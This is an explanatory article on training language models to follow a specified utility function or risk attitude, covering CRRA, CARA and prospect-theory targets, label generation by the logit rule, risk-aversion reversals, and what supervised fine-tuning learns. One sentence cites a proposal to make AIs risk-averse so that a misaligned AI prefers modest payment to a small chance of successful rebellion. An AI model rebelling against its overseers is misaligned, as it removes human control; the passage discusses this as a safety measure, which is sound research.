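# Training language models to choose by a specified utility function or risk attitude

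## What does it mean for a language model to choose by a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible payoff. An agent chooses by a utility function when, given options with uncertain payoffs, it picks the one with the highest average utility. Economists have long used such functions to describe how people handle risk, and researchers now also use them as training targets for language models. They choose a function, compute which option has the highest average utility in each of many decision problems, and adjust the model until its choices match. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

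Suppose an agent can choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral agent considers only the average payoff, so it takes the flip. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average payoff for more safety, so it may take the $40, depending on how averse it is. Most risk-averse agents would take the flip if the sure sum were only $5. A risk-seeking agent takes the flip, and would do so even if the sure sum were somewhat more than $50.

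### Expected utility and the common utility functions

Economists call an option with known payoffs and probabilities a lottery, or gamble. A sure sum is simply a lottery with one payoff. For a lottery L that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the utility function. When u is the function that a trained model's choices should follow, it is the target utility function.

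The certainty equivalent of a lottery L is the sure payoff CE that the agent values as much as the lottery, so u(CE) = EU(L). The agent is risk averse if its certainty equivalent is below the lottery's expected payoff, risk neutral if the two are equal, and risk seeking if its certainty equivalent is higher. In the example, the agent takes the $40 if its certainty equivalent for the coin flip is less than $40.

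The curvature of u determines the risk attitude. If the curve flattens as payoffs grow, the second $50 adds less utility than the first, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth less than a sure $50, which is risk aversion. A straight line gives risk neutrality, and a curve that steepens gives risk seeking. Adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change any choices.

Two families of curve appear throughout the literature on training models. The first has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

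u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln x when γ = 1

Here γ = 0 is risk-neutral, a positive γ is risk-averse, and a negative γ is risk-seeking. With γ = 0.5, the function is 2√x. The coin flip then has an expected utility of ½ × 2√100 = 10, the same as a sure $25, so the agent takes the $40. The agent flips the coin only if γ is below about 0.24. "Relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor does not change the choice.

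CRRA utility with γ = 1 is logarithmic, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with no other money would refuse any gamble that might pay nothing. The standard remedy is to apply u to total wealth. An agent with this utility then takes the sure $40 if it has $50 in the bank, takes the flip if it has $1,000, and is indifferent at $80. A question that doesn't state the agent's wealth therefore has no single right answer under this function.

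The second family has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

where E means the average over the lottery's payoffs X. Wealth drops out of the choice, since extra wealth multiplies every utility by the same positive number. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through the coin flip with α = 0.01 per dollar. The average of e^(−0.01X) is ½e^(−1) + ½ = 0.684, which gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. Such an agent flips the coin rather than accept $37 and declines the flip for $39. The price of ignoring wealth is a strong dependence on scale, as the table shows for a coin flip between a prize and nothing.

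| Utility function (no other wealth) | Prize $10 | Prize $100 | Prize $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (γ = 0) | $5.00 | $50 | $500 |
| CRRA, γ = 0.5 | $2.50 | $25 | $250 |
| CRRA, γ = −1 (risk-seeking) | $7.07 | $71 | $707 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $4.88 | $38 | $69 |
| Prospect-theory value function | $4.55 | $45 | $455 |

The CARA agent is almost risk-neutral when the prize is $10. It would sell its chance at $1,000 for $69, and its selling price never exceeds $69.32, however large the prize.

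The last row belongs to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point and does not use total wealth. The usual estimates for people, which Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, take as their benchmark, are an exponent of 0.88 and a loss-aversion factor of 2.25:

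v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses

The curve is only slightly bent for gains, so the agent chooses the coin flip over the $40. The loss factor has a much larger effect. A coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50 has an expected payoff of +$25, but its value is ½ × 57.5 − ½ × 2.25 × 31.3, or about −6.4, so the agent declines it. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, so training a model on the value function alone uses only part of the theory.

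### How a language model makes a choice

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each next token the network computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that a prompt lists the sure $40 as option A and the coin flip as option B, and asks for one letter. The model's choice then lies in two of those probabilities, P(A) and P(B). The rest of the literature mostly works with their log-odds:

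m = ln( P(A) / P(B) )

When m is zero, the model is equally likely to answer "A" or "B". Probabilities of 80% for "A" and 20% for "B" give m = 1.39, and 99% and 1% give m = 4.6. At the standard sampling temperature, m is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Lowering the temperature makes the letter with the higher logit more likely, and at zero the model always gives that letter.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule for picking a token is mathematically the same as the random utility model, which economists have used since the 1970s to analyse human choices. In that model the log-odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility:

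m = k × ( EU(A) − EU(B) )

The utility function determines which option the agent is more likely to choose, and the choice sensitivity, k, determines how strongly a gap in utility affects the odds. A model can therefore follow a utility function in a weak sense, where m always has the right sign, or in a strict sense, where m also has the right size on every question. Buchanan and Foster estimated k for models with a utility function over investment returns and found values ranging from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. A gap in utility that barely changes the Llama model's odds can therefore make the Gemma model's choice nearly certain.

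Real models depart from this picture in ways that anyone measuring or training them has to handle. Many favour a label or a position regardless of content. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, and several models, including Gemma 4, put almost all the probability on one letter. The remedy is to ask every question twice, with the options swapped the second time. Suppose m is 2.0 when the sure $40 is option A and −1.0 when the coin flip is option A. Half the difference, 1.5, is the lean towards the sure $40, and half the sum, 0.5, is the bonus for being listed first. Models may also put some probability on tokens other than the two letters, as Llama 3.1 70B did with about a quarter of it. Adding a third, plainly worse option also shifted the odds between the first two in every model, which would not happen with a strict utility maximiser.

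Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written, say, that the flip is worth $50, its final letter is often close to certain, so the uncertainty is mostly in what reasoning it will write. P(A) is then an average over all the reasoning the model might produce, and researchers estimate it by asking the same question many times. They do the same with commercial models whose logits they cannot see.

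An instruction in the prompt can change these probabilities, but only while it stays in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. This changes its weights (the numbers inside the network), so P(A) and P(B) shift even when the prompt doesn't mention risk. Much of this work uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices that researchers train and add to the network's large weight matrices while keeping the original weights frozen.

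### Why set a model's risk attitude

The main reason to specify a model's risk attitude is that people now delegate decisions with uncertain payoffs to AI. For example, the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. An instruction such as "invest this sensibly" doesn't specify how much risk to accept for a higher return, so the model uses its own default. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent serves its user best when its risk attitude fits the user's goals, which may call for more or less caution than the default. A second reason is safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes risk aversion as a safeguard, on the grounds that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion.

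### What attitudes models show without such training

Most recent evidence suggests that newer models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues gave fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They repeated each choice 50 times. For the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. A score of 9.49 counts as neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, and a model that switches between 9 and 10 scores about 9.5. The smaller models changed less steadily, and GPT-5.4 nano was more risk-averse than its predecessors, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of neutral.

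The newer models also gave steadier answers, except for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. When the team reworded the question or reversed the options, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly moved. Opus 5's shifted by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the team presented the offers. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 "more stable" than the others, but their figures measure spread, and Opus 5 has the largest spread, so it is the least stable of the four.

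Their explanation is that newer models compute the expected value and act on it, and the result of that calculation doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. This fits the finding that early models were closer to neutral when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning. Better arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because most of the older models also stated the expected value, nearly always correctly, but then chose based on the story around the numbers instead. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, the share of value-maximising answers that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% to 93%.

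Marks and Vollberg found a similar pattern with small sums, from £0.20 to £12. Five of their nine models took the gamble in 94% to 99.9% of trials where its expected value was higher than the sure sum, and in at most 10% of trials where it was lower. The other four were less consistent, and GPT-4o mini gambled about half the time even when the gamble was worse. When the two options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure sum, which shows slight risk aversion. Loss aversion was weak, with factors between 0.88 and 1.59.

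Current models' risk attitudes change with the stakes, so the models are not simply risk-neutral. In another test by Mikaelson and colleagues, the two payoffs were 50% below and 50% above an expected value that rose from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value at the low end and about 15% at the high end. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Neither of the standard families, CRRA and CARA, fits this pattern. A CRRA agent with no other wealth would give up the same percentage throughout, and a CARA agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up almost 50% at $10 million. In CRRA terms, Opus 5's γ rises from roughly 0.4 to a little over 1.

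Some models also choose differently depending on who receives the payoff. For the 20-token gamble, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. The first two seem to choose as if people dislike risk, which is true on average but wrong for many individual clients.

Reasoning models and conversational models also choose differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, varying the order, the wording as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. Across these variations, the leading reasoning models' choices correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. For conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and order and wording strongly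 affected their choices. For people it was 0.14, though the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from maximising expected payoff. The study used only three pairs of gambles, but the difference between the two kinds of model held up under resampling.

The two groups may differ less in risk attitude than in how consistently they choose the option with higher utility. When Ge and colleagues fitted prospect-theory curves to choices between explicitly described gambles, the exponents for the leading models all fell between 0.79 and 0.93, whether the model was conversational or not. The sensitivity parameter, the counterpart of k, differed much more. For gains, it was above 800 in the reasoning models and between 27 and 221 in the others. Ge and colleagues caution that such fits are unstable, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact values.

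Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without letting them reason. Each model chose between two portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, by answering with a single token, and the researchers fitted a quadratic utility function to its answers. All twelve were risk-averse, and the risk-aversion coefficient of the most averse, Ministral 3 8B, was nearly four times that of the least, Qwen3 8B. According to the fitted functions, Qwen3 would prefer a portfolio with a 12% expected return and a 40% standard deviation to one with 5% and 10%, while Ministral would prefer the second. This result need not contradict the finding of near-neutrality. The models were mostly older and could not calculate before answering, and the choices were about investment, the one setting in which Mikaelson and colleagues found even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly risk-averse.

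Whether a model's risk attitude carries over from one task to another is less settled. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models on drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of them kept the same order from most cautious to boldest on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two. However, a stable ranking doesn't establish a stable utility function, since all the models can become bolder or more cautious together. Consistent answers may also fail to predict behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94% of further choices, but its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

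These default attitudes come partly from training for other purposes. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between conversational and reasoning models mainly to training in mathematics, which pushes models towards expected value. They also examined checkpoints of open models after each training stage and found no systematic effect from DPO, so they suspected the earlier SFT stage. Work that deliberately trains a risk attitude begins by fitting or choosing a utility function. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did this with utility models from behavioural economics.

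## How are choice labels made from a utility function, and what does agreement with them show?

Once researchers have chosen a target utility function, a short program can generate pairs of lotteries, compute the expected utility of each option and record one option in each pair as the choice label. Without human annotators, thousands of training examples cost almost nothing.

### Generating and labelling the pairs

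For *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen generated 20,000 pairs of two-payoff lotteries. For each lottery, they drew an expected payoff between $100 and $1,000, a probability between 20% and 80% for the larger payoff, and a smaller payoff of at most 80% of the expected payoff. These three numbers determine the larger payoff. For example, with an expected payoff of $380, a 60% chance of the larger payoff and a smaller payoff of $200, the larger payoff is (380 − 0.4 × 200) / 0.6 = $500. In half of the pairs, the two lotteries have the same expected payoff and differ only in risk, while in the other half their expected payoffs can also differ.

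One of their pairs serves as the example from here on:

- Option A: a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200
- Option B: a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 70% chance of $50

Option A pays $380 on average and option B pays $335. Under logarithmic utility (CRRA with γ = 1), the expected utilities are

EU(A) = 0.6 × ln 500 + 0.4 × ln 200 = 5.85

EU(B) = 0.3 × ln 1000 + 0.7 × ln 50 = 4.81

so A is ahead by 1.04.

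The simplest rule labels the option with the higher expected utility as correct, here A. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) used this rule in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They computed the utility-maximising strategies for a selfish and a moral player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where two players decide in turn whether to cooperate. They then trained GPT-4o on those strategies. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, also used a fixed answer key, in which the correct answer is the best option under CARA utility with α = 0.01 per dollar.

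The other rule draws the label at random, with a probability that depends on the gap in expected utility:

P(label is A) = σ( k × (EU(A) − EU(B)) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This logit choice rule is the random utility model's equation for the log-odds m, rewritten as a probability. With k = 1 and a gap of 1.04, the label is A with probability 73.8%. If the same question appeared a thousand times in the training data, about 738 copies would be labeled A and 262 would be labeled B.

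Randomly sampled labels show both which option is preferred and how strongly, through the proportion of A's over many similar questions. A fixed label is A whether the utility gap is 1.04 or 0.001. However, some individual sampled labels contradict the target utility function.

Wang, Li and Chen describe their labels as sampled, but their appendix defines the "chosen" answer for DPO as the option with higher utility. If the appendix is literally right, the DPO model was trained on noise-free labels and the SFT model on noisy ones, which would affect any comparison between them.

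The logit choice rule is a form of the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor a strength s, and the first beats the second with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). Setting s = e^(k × EU) gives the logit rule. For logarithmic utility and k = 1, a lottery's strength is its certainty equivalent. Option A is worth a sure $347 to this agent and option B a sure $123, so the agent chooses A with probability 347 / (347 + 123), or 73.8%. The derivation of DPO also starts from the Bradley–Terry model.

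### The same k gives different amounts of noise

The sensitivity k is meaningful only relative to the units of the utility function. Doubling every utility leaves preferences unchanged but affects the labels in the same way as doubling k. The table applies k = 1 to the example pair under eight utility functions. Wang, Li and Chen used all of them as targets except the risk-neutral function and the one with γ = 2.

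| Target utility function | Certainty equivalent of A | Certainty equivalent of B | EU(A) − EU(B) | Chance of label A at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $380 | $335 | 45 | almost 100% |
| CRRA, γ = 0.71 | $357 | $166 | 3.78 | 97.8% |
| CRRA, γ = 1 | $347 | $123 | 1.04 | 73.8% |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | $313 | $70 | 0.011 | 50.3% |
| CRRA, γ = −5 | $459 | $818 | −4.8 × 10¹⁶ | almost 0% |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | $376 | $299 | 0.27 | 56.6% |
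| CARA, α = 2 | $299 | $95 | 0.19 | 54.7% |
| Prospect theory, reference point $500 | $394 | $270 | 133 | almost 100% |

The CARA rows use payoffs divided by 250 to avoid numerical underflow, as in Wang, Li and Chen's code. Their α = 2 therefore corresponds to 0.008 per dollar, close to the 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues use.

Under γ = −5, the utility of a payoff is its sixth power divided by six. The chance of $1,000 outweighs everything else, so B's expected utility exceeds A's by about 48 quadrillion, and the label is almost certain to be B. Under CARA with α = 2, A is worth more than three times as much as B in money, yet the label is almost as likely to be B as A. The currency unit also affects the utility gap. Stating the payoffs in cents would multiply it by 100 for the risk-neutral agent and by a trillion for γ = −5, but would leave it unchanged for logarithmic utility.

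If a researcher trained one model on each row with k = 1, the models would therefore differ in label noise as well as risk attitude. Wang, Li and Chen do not report their k, but their results imply a lower bound. With α = 2, CARA utility always lies between 0 and 0.5, so at k = 1 no label could match the higher-utility option with a probability above 62%. In their test data the target function predicted 98.6% of the labels, so k must have been above 8 for that target, or the utilities must have been rescaled to the same effect. It is sensible to set k separately for each target, so that the share of labels that contradict the target is about the same in every training set.

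### Risk-aversion reversals

The CRRA rows show a second problem, which setting k separately does not remove. Option A has the higher average and the smaller spread, and every risk-averse agent prefers it. Yet the frequency of label A falls from 97.8% at γ = 0.71 to 73.8% at γ = 1 and 50.3% at γ = 2, although one would expect it to rise with γ. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) uses its title term for cases in which the more risk-averse of two agents chooses the riskier lottery more often.

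Measured in money, the preference for A gets stronger, with the gap between the two certainty equivalents growing from $191 at γ = 0.71 to $243 at γ = 2. But the utility curve for γ = 2 is almost flat at payoffs in the hundreds, and the utilities of $50 and $1,000 differ by only 0.019. The logit rule adds noise of a fixed size to the utilities, and at γ = 2 that noise is much larger than the difference in utility between the options.

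Economists noticed the problem well before anyone applied the rule to language models. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, showed that higher estimated risk aversion need not mean safer choices in such models, and Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed how general the problem is. Their 2015 working paper opens with a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with 10% probability and $1 otherwise. A CRRA agent prefers the gamble only if γ is below 0.19. At k = 1, the probability of choosing the gamble falls to about 22% at γ = 0.75, as it should, but then rises to 33% at γ = 2 and approaches 50% as risk aversion becomes extreme. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that, under both CRRA and CARA, such a turning point exists for every pair of gambles where agents with low risk aversion prefer one and agents with high risk aversion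 prefer the other. Larger payoffs bring the turning point closer to the γ at which the agent is indifferent.

Giving each agent its own noise parameter k cannot restore the order everywhere, as Sung and Wincelberg proved. In their example, Anne has γ = 0.8, Bob has γ = 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure sum 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the payoffs triple, Anne takes the sure sum 62% of the time and Bob 65%. This happens because multiplying every payoff by t multiplies a CRRA utility gap by t^(1−γ). Tripling the payoffs raises Anne's gap by a factor of 1.25 and Bob's by 2.16, so at a large enough scale Bob takes the sure sum more often than Anne, whatever their noise levels.

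Sung and Wincelberg's result also covers noise that varies continuously from question to question, and it still holds when the rule uses certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities. Reversals are unavoidable when the second derivative of the less averse agent's utility function, divided by that of the more averse agent's, has no upper limit. This is true of any two different CRRA functions and any two different CARA functions.

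The damage to sampled training labels is limited, because the option with higher expected utility always has a probability above one half. The majority label is therefore correct, and a model that learns only the majority choice is unaffected. A model that learns the probabilities reproduces the reversal. At k = 1, a model that matched its labels perfectly would choose option B almost half the time for a target of γ = 2, but only about one time in 45 for the less risk-averse γ = 0.71. The noise also varies with the stakes within a single training set. For γ = 2, multiplying the payoffs by ten divides the log-odds by ten, so the labels are least reliable for the largest payoffs. For γ below 1, they become more reliable as payoffs grow.

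Fixed labels never produce a reversal, nor do labels flipped at a constant rate that is the same for every target. Wilcox's contextual utility divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst payoffs in the question. For the example pair, this gives 0.25 at γ = 0.71, 0.35 at γ = 1 and 0.58 at γ = 2, which is the right order. However, Apesteguia and Ballester found that the method can fail when a question has more than three different payoffs, and the example has four. They recommend adding the noise to γ, so that for each label the program draws a γ near the target and records what an agent with that γ would choose. In the example, any CRRA agent with γ above about −0.2 prefers option A, so with logistic noise of scale 1 the label would be A 71% of the time for a target of 0.71, 77% for 1 and 90% for 2.

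Another option is to keep the logit rule and change the utility function. Sung and Wincelberg suggest mixing two fixed CARA or CRRA curves and varying only the weights. The order can then hold everywhere if the noise levels are suitable. Not all economists agree that reversals disqualify the usual functions. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, consider a ban on all reversals too strict and propose a weaker requirement.

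### What accuracy can hide

The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of new questions on which the trained model's choice matches the label. High accuracy shows that the model makes the target's choices on those questions, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model has the target's risk attitude, because agents with different risk attitudes agree on most easy questions.

In the example pair, the risk-neutral agent and the agent with logarithmic utility both choose A, so the label rules out a strongly risk-seeking attitude and little else. Agents with different risk attitudes can agree on most choices. Suppose each choice is between the coin flip for $100 and a sure sum drawn uniformly between $0 and $100. An agent with γ = 0.2 values the flip at $42 and a risk-neutral agent values it at $50, so they disagree only when the sure sum lies between the two. A risk-neutral model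 would therefore score 92% against the γ = 0.2 target. It would score 75% against γ = 0.5, where the flip is worth $25.

Labels can be just as uninformative about how risk-averse the target is. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce a question from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark in which the agent has $70,000 in the bank. The first option loses all of it with a probability of 14% and otherwise wins $28,000. The second loses all of it with a probability of 22% and otherwise wins $890,000. The CARA target with α = 0.01 prefers the first option, although the second has an expected payoff almost 50 times higher. Every CARA agent with α above roughly 0.000024, about 400 times lower than the target's, has the same preference. The question therefore separates risk aversion from risk neutrality very well but gives almost no information about α. At these stakes the loss dominates the calculation, and a model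 could find the right answer simply by choosing the smaller probability of losing.

Noise in the labels limits the accuracy a model can expect to reach. Under logarithmic utility and k = 1, the best strategy for the example pair is to always answer A, which matches the label 73.8% of the time on average. A model that reproduced the target's probabilities exactly, answering A in 73.8% of cases and B in the rest, would match the label only 61.4% of the time (0.738² + 0.262²). Accuracy against sampled labels therefore favours a model whose probabilities are more extreme than the target's. Comparing the model's log-odds with k times the utility gap avoids this, because such a model then scores worse.

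### Better tests of the learned attitude

Interpreting an accuracy figure requires two reference points, the ceiling and the score of a simple rule that ignores the target. Wang, Li and Chen report the ceiling as an "oracle" row. It ranges from 94.3% for logarithmic utility to 99.9% for γ = −5, so a score of 93% would be close to the ceiling for logarithmic utility but about seven points below it for γ = −5. The natural simple rule is to maximise expected payoff, as Ge and colleagues' reference agent does. Scoring that agent on a training study's test questions would show how much of the accuracy could be achieved without any risk attitude. Marks and Vollberg compare their fits with an even simpler baseline, a model that uses only the overall rate at which the gamble was chosen.

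The choice of questions can lower the baseline. If both lotteries have the same expected payoff, a model that maximises expected payoff has no basis for choosing and scores 50% by guessing. Half of Wang, Li and Chen's pairs are of this kind. They show whether a model is risk-averse or risk-seeking but are poor at measuring how strongly, because whenever both payoffs of one lottery in such a pair lie between the two payoffs of the other, all risk-averse agents choose the narrower lottery, however mild or extreme their aversion. Zhang and colleagues went further in their DPO training data, using 600 pairs that set the CARA answer against the answer with the highest expected payoff. On questions like these, a risk-neutral model scores zero, but a model that always chooses the safer lottery scores 100%.

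Tests for over-caution close that gap with gambles that the target would accept. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5, or even a sure $130. A model that has only learned to avoid risk refuses the gamble. Dhoot and colleagues include a set of such questions. Zhang and colleagues tested their reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them, for both too little and too much caution. It rated risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Rating reasoning is easier than producing the right answer, so this result is weaker evidence of how a model would choose.

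Questions near the point of indifference test the degree of risk aversion most directly. The CARA agent values the coin flip for $100 at about $38, so choices on offers of $35 and $41 constrain α much more tightly than choices on offers of $5 and $90. Dhoot and colleagues built a set of gambles close to the target's indifference point. One of their trained models, based on Gemma 4 31B, was too cautious on all of them, so it had learned to be risk-averse but not to the right degree.

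Swapping the options also matters most on close questions, since Buchanan and Foster found that presentation visibly affects choices only near indifference. The options need to be swapped in the training data too, because if A is the safer option in most examples, a model can reach high accuracy by learning to prefer the letter A.

The most informative test is to fit a utility function to the trained model's choices and compare the estimated γ or α with the target. Wang, Li and Chen fitted utility functions to the choices of six models before training, using Bayesian methods to estimate parameters for a range of function families and checking each fit on new questions. The best function predicted 93.9% of choices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60.1% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and they warn that a parameter from a poor fit means little. For the trained models, they report accuracy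 and questionnaire scores but not refitted parameters, so readers cannot tell whether a model trained on γ = 0.71 ended up nearer to 0.71 or to 1.

Refitting also has weaknesses. Wang, Li and Chen's starting assumptions allow only positive values of γ, so their procedure could not recover the risk-seeking target of −5. A fit that uses the logit rule also has the reversal problem, since two values of γ can imply the same probability of a choice, and this can bias the estimate considerably. In data from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated γ at 0.66 with the logit rule and 0.75 with noise on γ. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by using a quadratic utility function in which the risk parameter enters linearly, so a higher value always moves the log-odds towards the safer portfolio.

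## What does supervised fine-tuning on choice labels teach a model?

Supervised fine-tuning makes the labelled answer more probable by lowering a loss, a number that measures the model's error on the training answers. If the answer is a single letter, the loss on one example is

loss = −ln P(label)

where P(label) is the probability the model gives to the labelled letter. Training lowers the average loss over all examples. The formula contains no utility function, so the model can only learn one from the labels.

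### What the loss rewards

Suppose a program labels the example pair by the logit rule, with logarithmic utility and k = 1. The label is then A with probability q = 0.738. If the model answers only "A" or "B", its average loss is

−q ln P(A) − (1 − q) ln(1 − P(A))

The derivative with respect to P(A) is zero when q / P(A) = (1 − q) / (1 − P(A)), which holds only at P(A) = q. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that reproduces the label probabilities. Since q came from the logit rule, the log-odds at this point are

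m = ln( q / (1 − q) ) = k × ( EU(A) − EU(B) )

This is the random utility model's equation, so a fully trained model's log-odds have the right sign and size. For the example pair, m is 1.04, and the model chooses A 73.8% of the time at the standard sampling temperature. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it chooses A every time. The starting model's preferences do not affect the result, so a model that initially gave B a 99% probability ends up with the same choice probabilities as one that initially gave A 99%.

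The table gives the average loss on the example pair for models with different probabilities of answering A.

| Model's P(A) | Loss with sampled labels (73.8% A) | Loss with a fixed label (always A) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 73.8% | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| 90% | 0.681 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.214 | 0.010 |

With sampled labels, a model that assigns 99% probability to A has a higher average loss than one that assigns 50% to each option, because its loss is very large on the 26.2% of labels that are B.

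With fixed labels, the loss keeps falling as P(A) approaches 100%, so m keeps growing until training stops. The final size of m depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and is a poor measure of the utility gap.

The derivation assumes enough data and a model flexible enough to fit it. In practice, each pair of lotteries usually appears with only one label, so the model has to infer the 73.8% from many similar pairs. If it trains on the same examples too many times, it can memorise the labels instead, including the ones that contradict the target. The model also has to compute something close to two expected utilities before it produces its first token. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, every SFT model scored below the ceiling set by the target function.

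### How a single label changes the model

The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds m gives the strength of each example's push on m. A label of A pushes m up with strength 1 − σ(m), and a label of B pushes it down with strength σ(m). In both cases, the strength equals the probability the model currently gives to the wrong letter.

Suppose the model starts at m = −2, so it answers A 12% of the time. Each A label then pushes m up with strength 0.88, and each B label pushes it down with strength 0.12. A labels are also more common, so m rises quickly. At m = 1.04, each A label pushes up with strength 0.262 and each B label pushes down with strength 0.738. A labels outnumber B labels in the ratio 0.738 to 0.262, so the pushes cancel on average and m settles.

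With fixed labels, nothing opposes the push toward the labelled choice, but the push shrinks as m grows and is only 0.01 at m = 4.6. Most of the learning therefore comes from questions that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a push on one question also shifts its answers to others. Through these shifts, the model can learn a general rule, whether correct or misleading.

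Before training, a model may put much of its probability on tokens other than the two letters, such as the first word of an explanation. The loss for a label of A then splits into two parts:

−ln P(A) = −ln σ(m) − ln( P(A) + P(B) )

The first part of the loss depends on the choice between "A" and "B". The second depends on the format and is the same whichever letter is the label. Suppose the label is "A" and the model gives 15% to "A", 25% to "B" and 60% to everything else. The loss is 1.90, of which 0.98 comes from the choice and 0.92 from the format. SFT reduces both parts at once by moving probability from other tokens to the two permitted answers and changing the balance between those answers. Even random labels would teach the format, so a falling loss early in training is weak evidence that the model is learning a risk attitude.

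### Letters, probabilities and worked answers

A training answer can include more than the letter of the chosen option, and its contents determine how much the model can learn about the rule behind the choice.

A single-letter label carries very little information. A fixed label for the example pair is A whether γ is 0.71, 1 or 2. Sampled labels differ in frequency between these three targets, but estimating the 73.8% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points would take about a thousand labels.

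A soft target gives the model the probability q directly, instead of letters sampled with that probability. The loss on each question is −q ln P(A) − (1 − q) ln P(B), which is the average loss over many sampled letters, so it has the same minimum without the sampling noise. If k is known, a single question can therefore distinguish utility functions that favour the same letter, such as those with γ = 0.71, 1 and 2.

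Soft targets also handle indifference well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first, but it chose consistently when the amount was $1,000 or $10,000. They interpret always picking "A" as a model's way of expressing indifference when it must choose. A soft target of 50% in both orders teaches the model to split its probability evenly between the two letters.

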